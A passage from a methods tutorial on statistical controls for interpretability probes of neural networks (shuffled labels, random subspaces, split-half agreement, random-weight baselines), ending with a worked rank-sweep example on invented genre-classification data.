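| Random labels | Memorisation, and labels leaking into the choice of directions | Text formats that match the labels |
| Random subspaces of the same rank | Results that almost any subspace would give | Outliers and confounds |
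| A model with random weights | Structure that comes from the input or the architecture | Confounds that only a trained model picks up |
| Several seeds and separate samples | Accidents of training or sampling | Artifacts that recur in every sample |
| A full-rank readout fitted on the same data | Features that the rank limit merged or removed | Faults that both readouts share |

### Random labels

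The selectivity measure uses random labels to detect memorisation. Random labels can also test a whole procedure, but only if the researcher uses the shuffled labels to repeat every step that used the real ones, including the choice of directions and rank. Otherwise the directions already fit the real labels, and the probe scores lower on the shuffled labels than it should. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) tested the full procedure on data with no real relationship, using a ridge probe and a version of PCA that uses labels. In all eight cases, the false-positive rate was consistent with the intended 5% or 10%.

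How the labels are shuffled also matters. *ParaGeo* sorts speech into 80 classes, with the same sentences appearing across classes. Applying one shuffle to every sentence would only rename the classes, so it shuffles the labels separately within each sentence. Accuracy was 9.5% with real labels and averaged 1.2% over 1,000 shuffles, none of which reached 9.5%. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes for word categories, swaps labels only between tokens that are similar in frequency, length and other simple properties, so that those properties can't explain the result.

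*Refit the Probe* (2026) combined ten label shuffles with three training seeds on small models, and average control accuracy stayed within a quarter of a point of the baseline. But random labels can't reveal a confound, as the probe of reasoning types showed. To measure how well wording alone predicts the labels, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore adds a classifier that uses only short strings of characters from the text.

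### Random subspaces

If two readouts find similar subspaces, we need to know how similar they would be by chance. Let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit vectors that span two k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. Their average squared overlap is

‖UᵀV‖_F² / k

A random unit vector in d dimensions has, on average, 1/d of its squared length along any given direction, and so k/d in a k-dimensional subspace. The expected overlap of two random k-dimensional subspaces is therefore k/d. For 64 dimensions out of 4,096, the expected overlap is 1.6%, and the actual overlap varies by only about 0.03 percentage points from one random pair to another.

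An overlap of 5% would be far above chance, but the subspaces would still have little in common. The chance baseline is also too low if the activations don't fill the whole space. If they vary equally in 200 dimensions and not at all in the rest, two random 64-dimensional subspaces within those 200 dimensions overlap by 32%.

Random directions can also test predictions. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes for whether a model is being tested had an AUROC of at least 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models. Random directions would average 0.5 whatever the activations contained, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. But their narrow spread around 0.5 shows that few directions separate the two classes well.

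A stricter test trains a new probe within a random subspace of the same rank, which shows how much the choice of directions matters. *Examining Social Attribution* runs a similar test with a random projection to 64 features, and notes that the result is not a chance baseline because the projection keeps some of the original information. The choice of directions mattered a great deal for the GPT-2 lens, where random projection did far worse than truncation.

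### Splitting the data

Let u be the true direction, and suppose that each half of the data gives an estimate whose squared cosine with u is c². Each estimate then has the form

c·u + √(1 − c²)·e

where e is an error direction perpendicular to u. The halves have independent errors, which are nearly perpendicular to each other in high dimensions. The cosine between the two estimates is therefore about c·c = c². The researcher doesn't know u, but the agreement between the halves shows how well each half recovers it.

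In the example with 16,384 samples, each half has 8,192, and the two halves' estimates have a cosine of about 0.81. The full sample gives a better estimate, whose squared cosine with the true direction is 0.90. With 1,024 samples, the cosine between the halves' estimates is only about 0.03, compared with a typical 0.016 for two random directions. For subspaces, the average squared overlap is about c⁴, so its square root gives c². Half the difference between the two halves' matrices also gives an estimate of Δ for Huang's stability rule.

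In this calculation, u is the direction the method would find with unlimited data. If that direction is an outlier dimension or encodes a text format that matches the labels, the method will find it in both halves, and the results will agree. For example, the earlier probe that relied mainly on format would come out almost the same in each half. To catch a recurring artifact, the second sample has to differ in whatever might be causing it, such as the source or layout of the texts.

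Changing only the training seed is a weaker test because both runs share the same sampling noise, but it gives the baseline for comparing a low-rank readout with a full-rank one, as with the tuned lens. The full-rank readout also needs its own regularisation, or it may do worse only because it overfits.

### Models with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis showed apparent responses in some brain regions because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods give plausible results even on networks with random weights.

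Its remedy is to run the full analysis on B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to three linear probes, with 100 random networks for each. In BERT, probes on every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The random versions of this model kept the trained embeddings, which explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference was clear by the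 final layers.

The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because its advantage over random networks grew in later layers and each probe had only 1,000 sentences.

Sparse autoencoders have produced similar results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions. A language model explained each feature, and they scored how well the explanation identified the tokens that activated the feature. For Pythia-6.9B, the trained and randomised models had similar scores. The scores fell almost to chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding.

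In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, but in random models most still responded to only one or a few. Someone who judges a component by how easily it can be named could therefore mistake a token detector for a feature that represents an abstract concept.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze part of the autoencoder at random values instead of randomising the model. This lowered results by only 3% to 8% on a test of how well five features predict concepts.

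Some tests do separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in individual activation dimensions. None passed its threshold in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 passed in a random version of Mistral 7B.

The layers where an effect appears can be more informative than its average size. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) probes for text that a model has memorised. In that paper, a Pythia-70M with random weights showed about three fifths of the trained model's average effect. A random network can't have memorised anything, so that part must come from differences between the texts. But the trained model's effect was strongest at the fourth layer, where it was about twice its average across layers.

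### What did training change?

A random network differs from a trained one in many ways, so the gap between them doesn't show which difference matters. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) addresses this with controls that copy one property of the trained weights into a random layer. In image networks, it measures how much of a layer's input a linear decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output.

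In 10 of 13 networks, the trained layers preserved less of their input on average than random ones. Copying the trained singular vectors improved reconstruction in 11 networks, while copying the trained singular values made it worse in all 13. These effects can cancel, so a near-zero gap between trained and random layers doesn't mean that training changed nothing. In ResNet50, the gap was −0.003 on a scale where 1 is perfect reconstruction, but the singular vectors alone contributed +0.035 and the singular values −0.021. No single property explained the gap in every network.

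The same approach would suit low-rank readouts. If a random layer with the trained layer's singular values gives equally low-rank activations, the low rank comes from those singular values and is not evidence of which directions the model learned.

### The objection to random-weight controls

Random networks also preserve real structure in their input. Each token has its own embedding, even when the embeddings are random, and random layers don't erase the differences between tokens. A probe that finds parts of speech in a random network is detecting something real, so calling the result a false discovery seems wrong. Heap and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may describe random networks faithfully.

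*The Dead Salmons* agrees that the other layers of BERT still contain part-of-speech information, but argues that a probe's advantage over guessing combines what the model has computed with what was already available in the input. Comparing the probe with a probe on a random network separates the two, and the difference measures what training added.

Comparing a trained model with a random network is a good way to check whether the model learned something, but not whether it uses that information. A trained model might carry the part of speech forward from its embeddings and use it in later layers, yet be no easier to probe for it than a random network. Only a causal test would show that the model uses it.

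### A rank sweep from start to finish

All the data in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether the middle layer of a model represents the genre of a text. The activations have 4,096 dimensions. There are 20 equally common genres, so chance accuracy is 5% and a probe can use at most 19 directions. The researcher takes one activation from each of 20,000 texts, trains low-rank probes on 16,000 and tests them on the other 4,000.

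| Rank | Accuracy | Accuracy, random subspace | Accuracy, random weights | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 5% | 10% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 25.7% | 5% | 15% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 44.2% | 6% | 24% | 0.70 |
| 8 | 68.0% | 6% | 34% | 0.78 |
| 16 | 68.4% | 7% | 34% | 0.57 |
| 19 | 68.3% | 7% | 34% | 0.52 |

The last column is the square root of the average squared overlap between probes trained on separate halves of the training texts.

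The researcher first repeats the whole sweep with 99 sets of shuffled labels and records the best accuracy at any rank each time. The highest of these is 6.1%, so the p-value is 1/100. Taking the best accuracy each time accounts for the six chances the real sweep had to succeed. Random subspaces do little better than chance, so the choice of directions matters.

Rank 8 is the smallest rank that reaches 99% of the peak accuracy. A rule that keeps 90% of the variance would have chosen rank 3 because of outliers, and a probe on those three components is only 8% accurate.

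Agreement between the halves falls at rank 4 and rises again at rank 8. This suggests that several directions have similar strength and that a cut at rank 4 keeps only some of them, with each half keeping different ones. If the eight extra directions at rank 16 were pure noise, the agreement would be √(8 × 0.78²/16) = 0.55. It is actually 0.57, so about one of the eight could be real.

A genre-by-genre comparison shows that the full probe identifies 61% of the 200 diaries and the rank-8 probe only 38%, mostly because it mistakes them for letters. Small gains in other genres hide this loss of 46 texts in the average. The researcher then tries rank 9, which wasn't in the original sweep. This restores accuracy on diaries and raises overall accuracy to 69.1%, with an agreement of 0.76.

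The probe on the random-weight model reaches 34% accuracy, so almost half of the trained model's advantage over guessing could come from vocabulary and other features of the input. All the texts in each genre also came from a single website, so the probes may partly be identifying websites instead of genres. The researcher collects 2,000 texts from other sites and tests the rank-9 probes on them without retraining. Accuracy falls to 51% for the trained model and 14% for the random one.

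The layer contains readable information about genre, and training made it much easier to read. Nine directions are enough to read it in these data, but the researcher should report an accuracy of 51%. Some of the nine may partly encode which website a text came from, so the researcher should refit the probe on texts from many sites before naming any of them. We still don't know whether the model uses these directions.
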